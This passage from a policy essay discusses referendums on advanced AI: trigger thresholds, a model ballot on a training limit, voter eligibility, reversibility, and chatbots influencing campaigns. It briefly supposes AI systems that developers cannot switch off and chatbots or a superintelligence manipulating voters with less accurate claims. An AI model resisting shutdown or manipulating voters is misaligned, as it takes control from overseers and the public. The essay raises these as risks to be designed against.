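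A country could set a trigger in advance, such as requiring parliament to hold a full review, and perhaps a referendum, before AI systems decide more than a fifth of benefit claims or court cases without a person checking them. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, and offices could evade it by having someone approve decisions without reading them. But a trigger would make the country more likely to decide while it still has the staff and skills to return to human decisions. Small decisions are a poor defense if one company could build superintelligence in a single step, because there may be no later decision at which to correct the mistake.

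### A model referendum

Suppose a country that is home to leading AI companies wants to hold a national vote. A citizens' assembly has examined the options, and parliament has passed an Advanced AI Act that limits how capable a system anyone may train. The ballot might ask:

> Should licensed companies be allowed to train AI systems above the limit in the Advanced AI Act, for two years and under the conditions in the Act? If Yes does not win, the limit stays in force.

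The Act would have to specify the options before the campaign begins, including which tests a system must pass, who can stop a training run and whether companies may release what they make. It would also have to define the limit. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. A limit based on tests of ability follows the danger more closely, but the regulator would have to keep updating the tests. Voters would therefore be approving a process as well as a text, as they do when they approve a treaty.

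A yes-or-no question suits this proposal better than it suited Brexit, because both answers have stated terms. But each answer would still group together voters who want different things. People who want a permanent ban and people who want stricter conditions would both vote No, so the government couldn't treat a No as permission for a permanent ban. Anyone who wanted to abolish the limit altogether would have to settle for Yes.

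Deciding who should vote is harder. The vote should probably include long-term foreign residents and 16-year-olds, because they will live under the result. It can't realistically include people in other countries, and voters have no right to accept serious danger on their behalf, so the Act should forbid any system that seriously endangers them.

Comparing the harm of a wrong Yes with the harm of a wrong No can't settle the voting threshold when people disagree enormously about both. A voter who thinks a wrong Yes would be 99 times as harmful as a wrong No should want a threshold of 99%. One who thinks delay would lead to as many deaths as AI might cause should want 50%, and no number between the two is neutral. It is better to make the step small enough that a wrong Yes would do limited damage and let a simple majority decide, though anything permanent should need more than that.

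Without the Act, companies would carry on while the country debated, so Parliament has to impose the limit first. A government could then make the temporary limit permanent by never calling the vote. The Act could prevent this by making the limit lapse if no referendum takes place within a year.

The draft does worst on reversibility. The permission ends after two years, but the trained systems will still exist. Thieves could copy them, and engineers will remember how they made them. The Act could require companies to keep the systems on secure computers and could stop banks, hospitals and ministries from coming to depend on them before a second vote. That would make the step mostly reversible, as long as the developers can still switch the systems off. If training might produce a system they can't switch off, the expiry date offers no protection, and the Act would have to ban such training.

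### Proceed, pause or take one step

The same country could instead ask voters whether to proceed with advanced AI in general, or whether to pause it.

| | Proceed | Pause | One bounded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a Yes would permit | Building and using AI, with few stated limits | Stopping work above a limit | Work above a limit for two years |
| What voters can know | Little about where it leads | The terms, and what life is like now | The terms and the end date |
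| What may be impossible to undo | Dependence on AI, or loss of control over it | Deaths and lost opportunities during the delay | The knowledge of how to build the systems |

Of the possible votes, a vote to proceed would fall furthest short of authorizing what its supporters would claim. Like the vote to leave the EU, it would combine people with incompatible hopes, from better medicine to a shorter working week. It could reasonably let a government license companies and spend money. It couldn't authorize anyone to hand irrevocable power to AI systems, because voters have no right to give away future voters' control over collective decisions.

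A vote to pause AI development needs less authority, since parliaments already ban dangerous activities by ordinary law. A referendum would mainly help make the pause last and convince other governments that it will. But "pause", like "leave" in the Brexit referendum, can mean many things. It might last six months, or until a treaty takes effect, or until the public changes its mind. The ballot should say what would end the pause. Otherwise it could be extended repeatedly, like the five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops that Swiss voters approved in 2005.

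The bounded step gives voters the clearest idea of what they are permitting, but approving one step makes the next harder to refuse. By the second vote, companies will have hired staff and built data centers, and voters will have got used to more capable AI. A series of Yes votes could carry a country through the whole transition even if voters would have rejected the end result at the start. As a safeguard, the regulator could prepare for a No before each vote, with plans for workers and investors, so that stopping remains feasible.

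None of these votes would bind rivals abroad, and many voters will care what those rivals do. Suppose 30 of 100 voters want a pause regardless, 35 want one only if rival countries pause too, and 35 don't want one at all. A proposal to pause alone fails 70 to 30, but a proposal to pause once rivals adopt equivalent limits passes 65 to 35. If a rival country's voters are split the same way and both countries vote only on pausing alone, neither pauses, even though 65% of voters in each would prefer that both did.

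A conditional vote could authorize a government to negotiate and sign an agreement whose main terms voters had already seen. Such a vote would achieve much less in a small country with no AI companies of its own. Icelanders could vote to keep AI systems out of their courts and schools, but the result wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence in California or Beijing.

### When AI joins the campaign

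AI may also influence how people vote on AI. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people talked with a chatbot that argued for a leading candidate in an election in the United States, Canada or Poland. In Canada and Poland, a conversation moved opposing voters about 10 percentage points toward the candidate. The researchers also found large effects on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, which is closer to a referendum. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

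Participants in experiments have agreed to talk with a chatbot and pay attention, so the effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign. But even a small effect could change the result of a close vote. If 40% of voters discussed the question with a chatbot and one in twenty of them switched from Yes to No, 2% of all voters would switch, enough to turn a 52–48 win into a tie. Because millions of people use the same few systems, the systems' mistakes would tend to push voters in the same direction instead of canceling out.

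Companies with a direct interest in the result would also run the chatbots that many voters privately consult about it. This is new, although newspapers and television have long influenced referendums. Chatbots can also help voters by explaining a long Act to people who would never read it. A country could require the companies to publish the instructions they give their chatbots about the referendum and to let both campaigns and independent researchers test the answers. It could also send every voter a printed summary that both sides had checked. These measures would do little about persuasion by anonymous accounts or by systems running abroad.

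Bryson Gillette's definition of superintelligent AI included being smarter than humans at persuasion. If someone builds such a system before the vote, the result may reflect what the system or its owners wanted more than what the public wanted. That is a strong reason to vote early, even though voters will then know less about what they are being asked to permit.
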